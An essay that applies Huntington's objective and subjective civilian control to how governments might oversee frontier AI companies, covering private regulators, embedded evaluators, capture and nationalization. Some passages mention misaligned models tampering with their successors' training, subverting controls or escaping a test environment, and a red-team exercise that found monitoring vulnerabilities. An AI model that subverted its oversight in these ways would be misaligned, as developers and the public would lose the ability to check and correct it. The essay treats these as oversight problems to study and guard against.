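# Objective and subjective civilian control as models for governing frontier AI companies

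## What objective and subjective civilian control mean

Objective and subjective civilian control are two ways for a government to keep its armed forces obedient. The American political scientist Samuel Huntington drew the distinction in the 1950s, most fully in *The Soldier and the State* (1957). Under objective control, civilians recognize the military as an autonomous profession, and in return its officers stay out of politics and obey whichever government lawfully holds power. Under subjective control, civilians make the military share the interests and outlook of a particular group, institution or party, so it obeys because it is on their side.

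Governments now face a comparable choice about frontier AI companies, the firms that develop the most capable general-purpose AI models. States want the capability these companies hold for defence, administration and economic growth, but also have some reason to fear it. Huntington did not write about such companies, but his two models bear on whether a state should want them to be independent and neutral or loyal, a question that most rules for AI leave open.

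### The problem both models address

A society that arms some of its members for protection gives them the means to rule it. The Classics of Strategy essay on *The Soldier and the State* calls this a paradox, because a society creates an institution of violence out of fear of others and then fears that institution too. *Military Officers as Neo-Classical Professionals* (Atkinson, 2023) traces this worry to Plato's *Republic*, where Socrates wonders how to find guardians who are dangerous to enemies and gentle to friends.

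Huntington restated the problem as a conflict between two pressures on every military. The "functional imperative" comes from threats to the society's security and pushes toward a strong military. The "societal imperative" comes from the society's ideologies and institutions, which may be hostile to military values. How much the two conflict depends on how severe the threat is and how much the society's values differ from those of soldiers.

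For most of its history, the United States avoided the collision by keeping its army small. It raised large forces in emergencies such as the Civil War and sent them home afterwards. Huntington thought the Cold War had ended this option, because the Soviet threat was permanent and two oceans no longer protected the country from long-range missiles. Civilians would have to live beside a powerful military in peacetime, and they needed a way to control it without weakening it. A state that crippled its AI companies would likewise gain control over them but lose the capability it wanted.

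### The officer corps as a profession

Huntington's solution rests on the claim that the modern officer belongs to a profession in the same sense as a doctor or a lawyer. For him, the marks of a profession are expertise, responsibility and corporateness. Swain and Pierce (2017) explain each in *The Profession of Arms*, a chapter of a handbook for American officers.

Expertise means a body of knowledge that practitioners master through long, specialized education and apply with judgment to particular cases. Huntington described officers' expertise as "the management of violence", a phrase he borrowed from the political scientist Harold Lasswell. It covers organizing, equipping and training a force, planning its activities, and directing it in and out of combat. The skill is running an organization that fights, so being a good marksman does not make someone a professional in Huntington's sense.

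Responsibility means that the professional must use this skill to serve a client, and the officer's client is society. In return, society gives the armed forces privileges. American forces, for example, have their own legal code, wide latitude in running their internal affairs and custody of nuclear weapons.

Corporateness is Huntington's name for the sense that members of a profession have of themselves as "a group apart". In practice, it also means that the profession sets and enforces standards, and so largely decides who enters, who is promoted and who must leave.

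Professions of this kind are recent and had to be built. In his 1960s encyclopedia entry *Civil-Military Relations*, Huntington dates their start to a Prussian decree of August 6, 1808, which opened officer ranks to candidates on the basis of education, professional knowledge and valor. Until then, most European officers had been aristocrats who took up their posts with little regard to training. Over the following century, Prussia added entry requirements, promotion by ability, a war academy and a general staff, and other European countries copied it. Before this change, Huntington writes, little stopped armed men from using their monopoly of violence for their own advantage.

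### Objective control: the army as tool

Civilians can offer a professional officer corps a bargain, which *Paradoxes of Professionalism* (Brooks 2020) describes as a division of labor that both sides respect. Civilian leaders decide when and why to use force. Officers plan and conduct the operations that serve those goals, and civilians leave them room to do it. Officers should press for the resources they think security requires and warn of the military consequences of a policy. They may not campaign for a party, and Huntington even wanted them to keep political considerations out of their analysis.

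Huntington argues that autonomy makes officers obedient rather than arrogant because of how they see their own competence. A professional officer guards his field jealously because he has spent a career mastering it, but the same training teaches him that he has no special competence outside it and so no claim to decide what the state should want. He can therefore accept a subordinate role without feeling that amateurs have taken his place. An officer corps without a profession of its own lacks this boundary, and Huntington argues that where military and political roles blur, officers have less reason to defer to politicians.

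The result is an army that he called the "tool of the state". It "stands ready to carry out the wishes of any civilian group" that gains legitimate authority, whatever its beliefs. He claimed that objective control minimizes the military's political power relative to all civilian groups and also makes military security most likely, because experts run the fighting.

Huntington faced an uncomfortable consequence of this neutrality in the case of Hitler's generals. Most of them, he wrote, had no political yearnings and wanted only to follow the proper professional course, but their duty to obey the leaders of the state clashed with their responsibility for its security. He thought professional standards justified disobeying a statesman's order if it was absurd by military standards and had no political content, such as telling individual battalions when to advance or retreat. He also made some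 allowance for disobeying illegal and immoral orders. But he held that the German officers who joined the resistance had forgotten that questions of war and peace were not theirs to decide.

Atkinson thinks the theory breaks here because Huntington left out a professional's duty to third parties. On the general theory of professions, a professional must use his skill for the client's purposes and not his own, but he must also stop the client from turning that skill against others. Atkinson would have officers owe protection to civilian society, and not merely to the regime that governs it, so they would have to refuse an order like Hitler's of March 1945 to destroy Germany's own infrastructure. This is persuasive for orders that extreme. But an officer who may judge when a government has betrayed society is no longer quite a tool, and someone would have to judge whether he had used that power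 properly.

Samuel Finer, a British political scientist, raised a different objection in 1962, which Huntington reported fairly in his encyclopedia entry. Finer argued that professionalism alone does not keep soldiers out of politics and may draw them in. Officers may see themselves as servants of the state rather than of the government of the day, or become so focused on security that they override all other considerations. Finer thought a separate belief in civilian supremacy restrains them. Huntington's defenders can answer that an army without that belief is not truly professional. But this comes close to making Huntington's theory true by definition, because if "professional" includes obedience, no coup could count as evidence against the theory.

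### Subjective control: the army as mirror

In its original sense, subjective civilian control means reducing the power of soldiers by increasing the power of civilians. Huntington objects that civilians are not a single party. In *Civil-Military Relations* he points out that two civilian groups may differ from each other more than either differs from the military, and that people who speak of civilian control usually mean control by their own side. Maximizing civilian power therefore always means maximizing the power of some civilians over others. The word "subjective" fits because the meaning of civilian control changes with the speaker.

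In *The Soldier and the State*, Huntington sorted cases of subjective civilian control by whether the group that gains power is a government institution, a social class or the supporters of a type of constitution. In seventeenth-century England, the Crown and Parliament fought over the army, and Parliament's supporters took civilian control to mean control by Parliament. After 1688, Parliament took charge of the army's money and discipline, while the monarch kept command. Aristocrats gained control as a class when they supplied nearly all the officers of Europe's armies. In the constitutional cases, democrats, fascists or communists each insist that only their own system keeps the military under civilian control.

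In every form of subjective control, civilians give the army their own interests and values until it becomes what Huntington called the "mirror of the state". In *Huntington in Canada*, Kasurak (2022) summarizes the process as one element of a divided civil order seeking dominance over the rest by demanding changes in the military that have nothing to do with security.

One-party states have taken subjective control furthest. Huntington noted that in communist countries the party organization ran throughout the armed forces, and a separate hierarchy of political commissars often paralleled the chain of command. The commissars are the standard example of penetration, which means placing people loyal to the rulers inside an organization to watch and steer it. Loyalty tests for appointment and promotion are a related method, as are some of the measures scholars call coup-proofing, such as purges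 and rival forces. Nazi Germany and the Soviet Union both built large armed forces under the secret police, so their regular armies had no monopoly of violence.

But subjective control need not be tyrannical. *Samuel P. Huntington and the Political Dimensions of Military Professionalism* (Nix, 2012) explains that the citizen militia of the early United States is also an example. Farmers and merchants took up arms when danger threatened and went home when it passed, some of them to political office. Nobody needed to check the militia's loyalty, since the militia was the citizenry. In both the militia and the commissars' army, soldiers obey because they share the views of those in charge.

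Huntington's main objection to subjective control was that officers fight badly if they defer to politicians on military questions or owe their rank to their opinions. His definition also implies a second objection. An army that obeys out of shared allegiance has no particular reason to obey the other side when it wins an election, so subjective control can work very well for a ruling group and still leave the state without a dependable army after a change of power.

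### Why legal limits are not subjective control

Huntington's distinction between objective and subjective control depends on whose interests and outlook the army comes to share. A law that binds an army is therefore not necessarily a form of subjective control, even though objective control rests on autonomy. Loose summaries of Huntington obscure this. *On Military Professionalism and Civilian Control* (Lord 2015), for example, describes subjective control as "direct and continuous involvement by the political authorities" in managing the forces. This is partly right, since Huntington did think that subjective control denies the military an independent sphere. But it defines subjective control by how much civilians intervene, so even an annual budget hearing or a surprise inspection would start to look like a step toward it.

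The American military, which Huntington regarded as professional, is subject to extensive legal control. Congress makes rules for the forces, and the president commands them. Federal courts review the work of military courts (NDU Press, 2017). Swain and Pierce treat these controls as compatible with professional standing and add that deference to military management of military affairs "is not absolute". Autonomy in Huntington's sense always applied within a sphere whose boundary civilians set by law.

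Civilian control established by law is not automatically objective control, as Huntington argued in *Civilian Control and the Constitution* (1956). He called the usual praise of the Constitution for securing civilian control a cliché that "could hardly be more inaccurate". The founders worked to secure civilian supremacy, but they provided for it in the only form they knew, before a professional officer corps existed. They divided authority over the forces between Congress and the president. In the twentieth century, generals therefore answered to both and learned to play one against the other. Nix describes how officers later held back-channel talks with congressional leaders, gave press interviews, and published studies to support their service's position in budget fights. This purely legal arrangement drew officers into politics even though it had no loyalty test.

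A better test is whether a measure tries to change the army's conduct or its allegiance. A statute that forbids an act, or an inspector who reports whether the army complied, works on conduct and can leave allegiance alone, while a loyalty test works on allegiance. The two kinds of measure can look similar, as oaths show. American officers swear to support the Constitution, which binds them to no person or party, whereas from 1934 German soldiers swore obedience to Adolf Hitler by name. The law required both oaths, but only the second tied the army to a particular ruler. Some measures remain hard to place. Swain and Pierce say that a democratic society may step in when it thinks military practices should conform to public norms, and Huntington might well have called some of those interventions subjective. Peter Feaver, a political scientist who studies civilian control as a matter of monitoring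 and punishment, deals largely with measures that Huntington's two categories leave unclassified.

### From the army to the AI company

A state might fear a frontier AI company for several reasons. If ministries, banks and armed forces come to depend on a company's models, the company could withdraw or quietly degrade them in a dispute. The company also knows far more than any regulator about what its systems can do. Models that can find software flaws, plan operations and do the work of many skilled people would help anyone who wanted to seize power, and company insiders have the earliest and least restricted access to them. If insiders tried to use the systems to seize or escape lawful political power, that would be an insider power grab, the nearest equivalent to a coup.

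People who argue about AI companies rarely use Huntington's terms. They debate licensing, nationalization, outside testing and the terms of government contracts. Describing one of their proposals as objective or subjective control is an interpretation, not the proposer's own claim. Huntington's work leaves room for this comparison. In the encyclopedia entry, he wrote that the everyday problem of civil-military relations in a modern state concerns "the role of expertise in politics" more than the role of force, and he looked for parallels in political leaders' dealings with scientists, economists and diplomats. An AI company fits that description better than it fits that of an army trying to seize power.

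His terms carry over roughly as follows.

| Huntington's term | In an army | In a frontier AI company |
|---|---|---|
| The civilians | Elected leaders, the legislature and the officials who answer to them | The same people, acting as regulators and often also as customers |
| The officers | The professional officer corps | The executives, researchers and engineers who decide how to train, test, secure and release models |
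| The instrument of power | Troops and weapons | The models and the computing power that runs them |
| The separate sphere | Training, tactics and the conduct of operations | Training methods, safety testing and security engineering |
| Decisions for civilians | War and peace, the aims of a campaign, the budget | Which uses the law permits, and how much risk the public should bear |
| The professional ethic | Political neutrality and obedience to any legitimate government | Equal service under any lawful government, and no use of models for partisan or private power |
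| Objective control | Autonomy within the sphere in return for neutrality | Technical discretion under shared professional standards in return for neutrality |
| Subjective control | Commissars, loyalty tests, promotion by allegiance | Leaders chosen for allegiance, officials placed inside to steer decisions, models trained to favor the ruling group |

The last entry has no military counterpart. A ruler who wants an army to reflect his views has to influence its officers, but in an AI company he can also change the product. A model trained to favor one party would carry that preference into every office that used it, even if the company's staff remained as politically neutral as Huntington wanted officers to be.

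The row for the professional ethic describes an aspiration. AI developers clearly have expertise, but no common school trains them, no professional body admits or expels them, and their employers answer to investors as well as to the public. The comparison may fail at several points, and one is whether a firm can be a profession.

The boundary of the separate professional sphere can also move, as it has in the military case. After 1945, Swain and Pierce recount, no officer had any experience of using nuclear weapons to deter a war, and economists, game theorists and political scientists took over the theory of the subject. Presidents and their aides then used global communications to involve themselves in military execution more than earlier presidents could have, and professional autonomy shrank. Similarly, a company's claim to decide for itself when a model is safe enough to release holds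 only as long as its staff know more about the question than anyone outside and the public regards the question as a technical one.

The point about legal limits also applies to AI companies. A law that requires a company to test its models for dangerous abilities does not make the company an arm of the ruling party. An embedded evaluator, meaning an outside assessor with access comparable to an employee's, does not do so either, as long as the evaluator reports what the company does and has no say in whom it serves. If the government of the day could pick evaluators for their politics and let them overrule the engineers, the evaluators would be acting as political commissars.

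## The case for professional autonomy under outside standards

Objective control of AI companies would give developers technical discretion in return for political neutrality and compliance with standards that outsiders can enforce. No one appears to have defended this whole arrangement in Huntington's terms, so the strongest case for it has to draw on narrower work on subjects such as liability law, corporate governance and outside testing.

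### Why autonomy might bring competence and obedience

The easier half of the case for autonomy is that governments would run AI development badly. The policy researcher Dean Ball gives several reasons in *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025). Agencies adopt new technology slowly, but they would probably need to use AI to oversee it. Congress often underfunds them. Ball's example is the Bureau of Industry and Security, whose mission has bipartisan support but which enforces American export controls on AI chips with outdated computer systems. Legal definitions also become obsolete. Many thresholds meant to identify frontier models would have missed the first reasoning models because their drafters had not foreseen that way of training.

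Ball concedes that the British and American AI safety institutes recruited able staff, so governments can acquire expertise. But officials who can check a company's work may not be the best people to do it, and a minister who dictated a training method would probably get a worse model.

It is harder to show that autonomy would make developers obey. An engineer with the outlook Huntington described in officers would claim authority over whether a test is sound, but not over who should govern. Autonomy would also give companies a reason to stay out of politics, since a company that used its models to help a candidate could lose the freedom to run its own research. These arguments are speculative. Researchers have studied whether professional armies stage fewer coups, but it is an open question whether norms can bind the leaders of AI companies at all.

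The argument from a change of government seems stronger to me than either of these. Suppose an administration fills the leadership of an AI company with its allies and then loses an election. The new government inherits systems that its opponents built and still run. It can distrust them or purge the staff, but a purge loses expertise and teaches those who remain that their careers depend on politics. If the staff had been neutral, the new government could give them different aims. The weakness is that a government must give up some control now so that its rivals will not have it later. That benefits parties that expect to alternate in power, but a government that does not expect to lose has little reason to accept it.

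### Licensed private regulators

Ball's proposal is the most developed design for the outside standards, though he does not make the comparison with officers. A legislature would create a commission to license private bodies, which would write safety and security standards for AI developers. Developers could choose whether to seek certification, and each private body would conduct annual audits of the developers it certified.

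In exchange, a certified developer would receive a safe harbor from tort liability, so that people injured by a customer's misuse of its model could not win damages from the developer. The developer would lose this protection if it acted recklessly, deceitfully or with gross negligence, and the private body could withdraw it for breaches of the standards. The protection would not cover the developer's own conduct, so people could still sue if a model escaped from its test environment and defrauded them. Ball would also accept a weaker version limited to harms below some threshold, such as $500 million in property damage.

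He chose liability as the incentive because he thinks lawsuits would govern AI development badly. People can't sue a phone company for fraud committed over its lines. But courts ask whether a harm was reasonably foreseeable, and almost any misuse of a general-purpose model is foreseeable in some sense, because people use intelligence in everything they do. Judges and juries with no particular expertise would then write the first standards, in whatever order the cases arrived.

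If developers can choose their regulator, they may choose the most lenient one. Ball proposes to deter this with collective punishment. If a private regulator overlooks serious failures at one company, the commission can revoke the regulator's license, and every company it certified loses the safe harbor. Careful companies therefore have a reason to avoid lax regulators. The threat may be hard to carry out because there are few frontier companies, and if most of them used the same regulator, revoking its license would expose most of the industry to lawsuits at once. Ball calls the measure a blunt instrument and intends it only for serious misconduct.

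The division of labor is close to Huntington's. Ball thinks conflicts between AI companies and groups such as lawyers or hospitals are political and belong to legislatures. The commission would judge only whether an applicant is technically able to certify developers, and it would have no broad power to make rules.

But an AI company could opt out of Ball's proposal or choose its own inspectors, while an army can do neither under military law. The proposal also targets physical injury and property loss, and the threat of losing protection against lawsuits over customers' misuse would hardly deter an insider planning a power grab. To turn the proposal into objective control, a legislature would have to make certification compulsory for frontier companies and add political neutrality to the standards. Ball would probably resist the second change, because he wants the law to forbid the commission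 from considering anything beyond the harms his safe harbor covers. He has a point, since a partisan commission could abuse a vague duty of neutrality.

### Entry, codes, discipline and politics

Having a regulator does not make a field a profession, because a profession also controls who enters it. AI companies hire whom they like. Licensing every engineer would be excessive, and an exam in a field that changes monthly would soon be out of date. Licensing a few roles, such as the person who approves a model's release or the head of security, would be more plausible, but it would still require an agreed curriculum and a body to examine candidates.

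Written codes are more developed. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates frontier AI models, has collected the safety policies of eight companies, including Amazon, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI, and described their shared commitments to evaluate and reduce severe risks. But each company writes its own policy and can rewrite it. The policies also mainly concern what models might do, whereas a professional code in Huntington's sense would bind individuals and specify whom they serve. A common code would need to cover, for example, what an engineer should do when the chief executive asks for a model that quietly favors one party.

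Peer discipline barely exists in the AI industry. The Association for Computing Machinery, a large society of computer scientists, has a code of ethics, but engineers can work at an AI company without belonging to it. The Frontier Model Forum, the industry's own body, reached an agreement among companies to share information in March 2025. Ball notes that companies that share such information directly risk antitrust investigations. Letting them punish one another's staff would be riskier still, because a company could use a disciplinary case to hurt a competitor. A panel of academics, evaluators and former employees might avoid this problem, but it would need a sanction that followed a person between employers.

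A ban on partisan activity would be the largest change. American law leaves AI executives free to donate and lets companies spend money on elections. The companies also lobby over their own regulation. OpenAI and others in Silicon Valley argued for self-regulation when they opposed SB 1047, a California bill on frontier AI that the governor vetoed in 2024. Under Huntington's standard for officers, executives might still be allowed to testify that a safety rule is unworkable, but they could not make political donations or endorsements. Free-speech law would probably stop Congress from imposing such a ban directly on private citizens. Companies could adopt one themselves, or governments could try to make it a condition of contracts, though courts might question that too.

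An AI company that advised as officers do would warn a ministry on the record that a model is too unreliable for some task, then leave the decision to the ministry. No settled procedure of this kind governs AI suppliers. They negotiate contracts and can refuse them, as Anthropic did when it rejected the Pentagon's terms. A refusal resembles an officer's resignation when the government can turn to several comparable suppliers, but it works as a veto when only one company has the capability. Whether a refusal is compatible with objective control therefore depends on which other suppliers are available, and that can change from year to year.

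### Borrowing from independent agencies

Safety staff inside a company face a similar problem, because they advise a chief executive who can remove them. In *What AI Labs Can Learn From Independent Agencies About Self-Regulation*, Caputo (2024) proposes protections modeled on bodies such as the US Federal Reserve. The Fed's governors serve staggered 14-year terms, a president can remove them only for cause, and its funding does not come from congressional appropriations. Caputo argues that a president who controlled the Fed directly could overheat the economy before every election.

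OpenAI was Caputo's test case. As he described it in October 2024, a Preparedness Team tested models for dangerous abilities and reported to a Safety Advisory Group, which decided what to send to the company's leaders and board. The chief executive appointed that group after consulting the board. Its members rotated yearly and had no protection from removal. The board was supposed to check the chief executive, but it relied on information from people he had chosen.

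Caputo would have the board ratify appointments and protect members from dismissal. He would also pay for safety work from a fund that does not depend on the company's growth, and have safety teams report directly to the board. These steps would cost a company of that size little, but they would slow decisions. He acknowledges that American courts have been turning against independent agencies for much the same reason, but answers that a president at least serves the public, while in an AI company profit and the public good can diverge.

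This fills a gap in the military comparison, because an AI engineer's professional judgment needs protection from the employer as well as from the state. But that protection depends on the board's power. OpenAI's board removed Sam Altman as chief executive in November 2023, and within days he was reinstated and the board was replaced. By Caputo's account, almost half of the company's AI safety researchers then left. He concludes that companies would need outside regulation even with his reforms.

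### Evaluators inside the companies

Independent assessment is the part of the bargain that developed fastest in 2026. The argument for placing assessors inside companies is that testing a finished model comes too late. According to Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026), such tests miss the harm a misaligned model could do while the company is still using it internally, for example by tampering with the training of its successor. They also miss the company's procedures, such as whether its monitors cover every use of a model, on which much of the risk depends.

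On October 15, 2026, Anthropic announced employee-like access for a team from METR in *An update on independent evaluators* and compared the team's members to the resident examiners who work inside large banks. Six METR staff moved into Anthropic's offices with company equipment and internal tools, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026).

A month later, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* named four outside assessors: Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce. Their tasks are narrower. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a team of six that will spend four months investigating whether models try to subvert the controls on themselves or their successors. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a six-week assessment of OpenAI's own alignment tests.

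The terms differ most in what a company may do to a report before the public sees it. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) wrote *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* for METR under Anthropic's older terms, and saw only the company's internal report.

| Arrangement | Access | Company's power over publication |
|---|---|---|
| METR's review under the older terms | One internal Anthropic report | Anthropic could veto the review or redact any part, and did neither |
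| METR's team inside Anthropic | Close to an employee's | No veto, but Anthropic may require narrow redactions |
| Anthropic's other evaluators | Less than METR's | More limited rights to publish |
| OpenAI's four assessors | A scope agreed in advance | OpenAI may redact confidential information and request delays |

Losing the veto matters, but redaction can still remove a lot. METR staff spent eleven weeks at Anthropic, from August to October 2026, studying how much AI was speeding up the company's research. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), they held about fifteen interviews and examined internal data on computing power, headcount and AI use. They concluded that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks at about twice its earlier rate, though they also found 1.3 or 3 times plausible.

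METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic could redact any non-public information and removed most of the evidence METR found most informative. Anthropic said it did so because the material could help other developers move faster. METR had the right to disclose the redactions and whether its findings depended on them, and it published a table of the evidence it could and could not discuss. The public therefore got an independent conclusion but had to take much of the evidence for it on trust. A regulator with no more access than the public would be in the same position.

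OpenAI's arrangement has drawn sharper criticism. Altman had pledged in September to give outside evaluators employee-level access. Mowshowitz welcomed the choice of assessors but wrote that the agreements do not meet that pledge (*OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, 2026). Researchers told NPR much the same (*OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough*, 2026). By December 4, Apollo was saying that OpenAI had narrowed its pilot and that Apollo might be unable to reach a definite finding (EconoTimes, *Apollo Says OpenAI Limited Access During AI Safety Pilot*, 2026). Apollo could say this publicly because it had insisted on the right to explain the limits of its work.

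### The objection from capture

Critics of self-regulation expect the people who set and check the standards to end up serving the companies. Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, argues that it is not, because METR is too small and too close to the company, and because Anthropic can revoke whatever authority METR has. Gyges quotes METR's acknowledgment that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies and that it shares a research center with some of them. A financial auditor with comparable ties might have to withdraw from the audit.

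METR acknowledged in its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* that its need for good working relationships with companies affected how it designed the exercise and which redactions it contested. It sometimes left out unflattering claims that were neither solidly defensible nor central to its assessment. This required no bribery, and Ball expects capture to work this way, through ordinary contact between people who need each other's cooperation.

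Defenders of private standards can reply that industry can capture government regulators too, and that regulators know less than the companies they oversee and so tend to defer to them. Ball adds that every industry AI threatens, from law to health care, would lobby a single AI regulator for rules that protect its own business. If private bodies competed to set standards, these industries would have no single body to lobby. To keep the private bodies independent of the AI companies, he suggests making their staff sell any shares in AI firms, barring recent industry employees from their boards and capping the proportion of staff who recently worked in the industry.

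Friendly outsiders can also find real faults. In October 2026, METR reported that one of its employees and one from Redwood Research, another safety organization, had spent three weeks attacking OpenAI's system for monitoring misaligned behavior and found several new vulnerabilities. METR's only compensation from Anthropic for its assessment there was free use of the company's models, and it had raised about $71 million in funding commitments over six months. It has the money to operate without a company's goodwill, though losing that goodwill would also mean losing access.

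I think this reply rebuts the claim that private evaluators are bound to be worse than officials. It does not answer Gyges's point about authority. A bank examiner works for an agency whose powers come from law, and the bank cannot dismiss the examiner. METR is at Anthropic because Anthropic agreed to it. Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) acknowledges that there are no standards yet for what embedded evaluators may see or how they should report, and no settled way to fund them. Anthropic and Accenture, a consulting firm that also helps businesses deploy AI, each expect to invest at least $1 billion over five years in building evaluation capacity, which makes it harder to regard Accenture as impartial.

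A legislature could supply the missing authority by requiring frontier companies to admit licensed evaluators and forbidding them to dismiss an evaluator over a finding. It could also give a public body access to the unredacted evidence under secrecy rules. Someone would still have to license the evaluators. Ball's commission would combine officials from technical agencies with members appointed by Congress and the president, ideally from outside government. This divides the power to make appointments, but a president whose party controlled Congress could still fill most of the seats.

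## The case for loyalty and government presence inside companies

Subjective control would secure a company's allegiance by choosing or watching the people in charge, whereas auditors and embedded evaluators do not try to influence that allegiance. Supporters of nationalization, officials who want assured access to models, and writers worried about China have each made part of the case for subjective control.

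### Why neutrality might not satisfy a government

Objective control depends on officers who have sworn to serve any legitimate government and would lose their careers if they broke that oath. AI executives have made no comparable promise. In most industries this hardly matters, because the state can punish a company that misbehaves. But if a company's systems were powerful enough to let it resist any punishment, discovering a betrayal afterward would do little good. Control would have to work beforehand, through what the company's leaders want and who is present when they make decisions.

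Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, wrote in the 2024 essay series *Situational Awareness* that he expected AI far more capable than any human within the decade. He thought a private chief executive in command of it might be able to overthrow the US government. He preferred a government project with a military chain of command, subject to the Constitution and the ordinary checks on the executive branch.

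Companies also cannot be neutral about everything, since someone has to decide what a model will refuse to do. The Cairo Review's *Will Washington and Beijing Nationalize AI Labs?* treats Anthropic's quarrel with the Pentagon as a dispute about who draws the line between safe use and strategically necessary use. A minister may not care whether a refusal comes from conscience or partisanship, because in both cases a private policy has overridden a public decision.

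The democratic version of the argument is that voters chose the government and can remove it, but they did not choose company executives. In November 2025, the American television program *60 Minutes* asked Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, who had elected him and Sam Altman. He conceded that no one had and said he was uncomfortable with a few companies making such decisions about AI.

Voters do not choose the heads of banks or airlines either, so the argument also needs the premise that AI companies hold something like public power. The companies' own actions have lent this premise support. Anthropic at first withheld its Mythos model from the public because of its ability to carry out cyberattacks, and gave it only to selected technology companies and organizations that maintain critical software. The Cairo Review argues that Anthropic thereby conceded the central premise of state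 control, that some capabilities are too consequential for an ordinary product launch.

Even if that premise is true, an election gives a government only the powers of its office, and American voters elect Congress as well as a president. The premise is therefore a good reason to put AI companies under laws made by elected officials, but a much weaker reason to put a president's allies in charge of them, because Congress may object and the next president probably will.

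The argument based on rivalry with China is about reliability. Elly Rostoum, writing for CEPA, a Washington policy institute, points out that Chinese law requires companies to support state objectives, while American companies may refuse defense work or attach conditions to it. American law compels help only in narrower cases, such as telecommunications companies' duty to assist with surveillance of foreigners abroad. Rostoum asks whether this difference is a strategic handicap or a deliberate choice about how to use power. People who see it as a handicap conclude that a government competing with China cannot let its best supplier opt out.

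But China's legal power over its companies does not seem to have brought its AI labs closer to the military than contracts have brought American ones. The Cairo Review finds no evidence that Chinese AI labs are deeply involved in military work, and notes that Anthropic had engineers working inside the National Security Agency, the American signals intelligence service. This may understate the Chinese labs' involvement, since an American official told Reuters in June 2025 that DeepSeek was aiding China's military. Still, Beijing has reasons to hold back, because its labs need elite engineers, commercial customers and freedom to experiment, and could fall behind if they answered mainly to bureaucrats.

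### How rulers build loyalty into an army

Eric Nordlinger, an American political scientist, described the general method in *Soldiers in Politics* (1977) and called it the penetration model. Civilian rulers fill the armed forces with their political ideas and their own people. Officers learn these ideas in academies and training, and must accept them to be promoted. Political personnel at each level watch the officers and report on them. Nordlinger also thought most coups begin when officers defend their institution's interests, including its autonomy. Penetration is therefore risky to introduce in an army already used to running itself.

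Political commissars go back to the 1790s, when French revolutionaries sent representatives to their armies, and the Bolsheviks later gave the role its modern form. The Soviet bloc also used several other mechanisms, including the secret police, military counter-intelligence and the party's own militias, according to *Building an Army in a Democracy in Hungary and Poland* (Fields and Jensen, 1996). Russia still puts deputy commanders for political work in its units. According to Washington Monthly (2026), regular officers often see them as a burden that divides command and puts political reliability ahead of effectiveness.

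Commissars may matter less than generals who are party members themselves. *The Party in Uniform* (Perlmutter and LeoGrande, 1982) uses the term "dual-role elites" for such people. In communist states, almost every important official outside the party apparatus was also a party member, so serious disputes between army and party became disputes inside the party. The officers then took the party's decision back to the army and carried it out. When a commander seemed to put another loyalty above the party, as the Soviet marshal Georgy Zhukov did, the party quickly removed him. As of 1982, no army had overthrown a ruling communist party.

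Tanzania built a system of this kind almost from nothing. In January 1964 soldiers arrested their British officers and seized the airport and radio station in Dar es Salaam, and the government needed British troops to regain control. It then abolished the army and recruited a new one. *Civilian control of the military in Tanzania and Zambia* (Lindemann, 2010) describes how the ruling party required recruits to be members, introduced commissars and eventually devoted up to a quarter of training time to political study. From 1971 the party had committees at every level from the military company upward. It also recruited a citizens' militia, about 100,000 strong by the mid-1980s, whose reserve answered to the party rather than the army.

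In Tanzania, the party was also loyal to the army. Officers could hold party and government posts without leaving the army, and by 1982 military personnel made up more than 30 percent of regional party secretaries. Between 1970 and 1990, the military's share of the national budget rose from 4 to 14 percent, while education's fell from 14 to 4. The country has never had a successful coup, which Lindemann attributes to officers' stake in the existing order.

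Rulers without a mass party have used family, tribe and sect instead. *Coup-Proofing* (Quinlivan 1999) studies Saudi Arabia, Iraq and Syria. Syria had fifteen successful coups between 1949 and 1970, but Hafez al-Asad, who took power in the last of them, was still president in 1999. Each of the three regimes put people with special loyalties in the posts a coup would need, built a second army beside the regular one, and ran several security agencies that spied on the army and on one another. Iraq's regime had learned the value of several agencies in 1973, when its only security chief nearly carried out a coup. These measures were expensive, and oil paid for much of them in Saudi Arabia and Iraq. *The Myth of Coup-proofing*, which covers coups in the region from 1950 to 2013, concludes that such measures give rulers time but leave the underlying risk high.

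Quinlivan found that these regimes also improved their regular officers' technical skill while trying to break up their sense of belonging to one body. A skilled officer understands how much force he would need to beat the second army, so he wants more units in the plot, which makes it easier to discover. A ruler can therefore encourage expertise while suppressing corporateness, two qualities that Huntington expected to grow together. A government could do the same with AI engineers by paying for their research and discouraging any professional body that might speak for them.

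### Possible counterparts in an AI company

None of these techniques carries over exactly, but most have a recognizable equivalent.

| Technique | In an army | Possible counterpart in an AI company |
|---|---|---|
| Loyal appointments | Relatives or party members in the posts a coup would need | Government approval of chief executives, or board seats for its allies |
| Commissars | Political officers in each unit | Officials or party committees inside the company with a say over training and release |
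| Rival forces | A second army that answers directly to the ruler | A favored contractor with priority for chips, electricity and classified work |
| Overlapping watchers | Several security agencies | Several agencies, cloud providers and competitors that report on the company |
| Purges | Removal of suspect officers | Pressure to dismiss or not to hire particular people |
| Shared interests | Pay, budgets and political posts | Equity stakes, contracts and military commissions |
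| Absorption | An army that forms part of the ruling party | Nationalization |

A government could not fill a whole company with its supporters, but it would need them in only a few critical positions. Quinlivan calculates that a community would need more than 70,000 members to supply 10,000 soldiers, even if every man between 20 and 39 served. Rulers therefore save their most trusted people for such positions and recruit everyone else more widely. In an AI company, the critical positions would be held by the people who can copy the model's weights (the numbers that make up a trained model), approve its release or direct the training of its successor. Some of these people are also among the hardest to replace.

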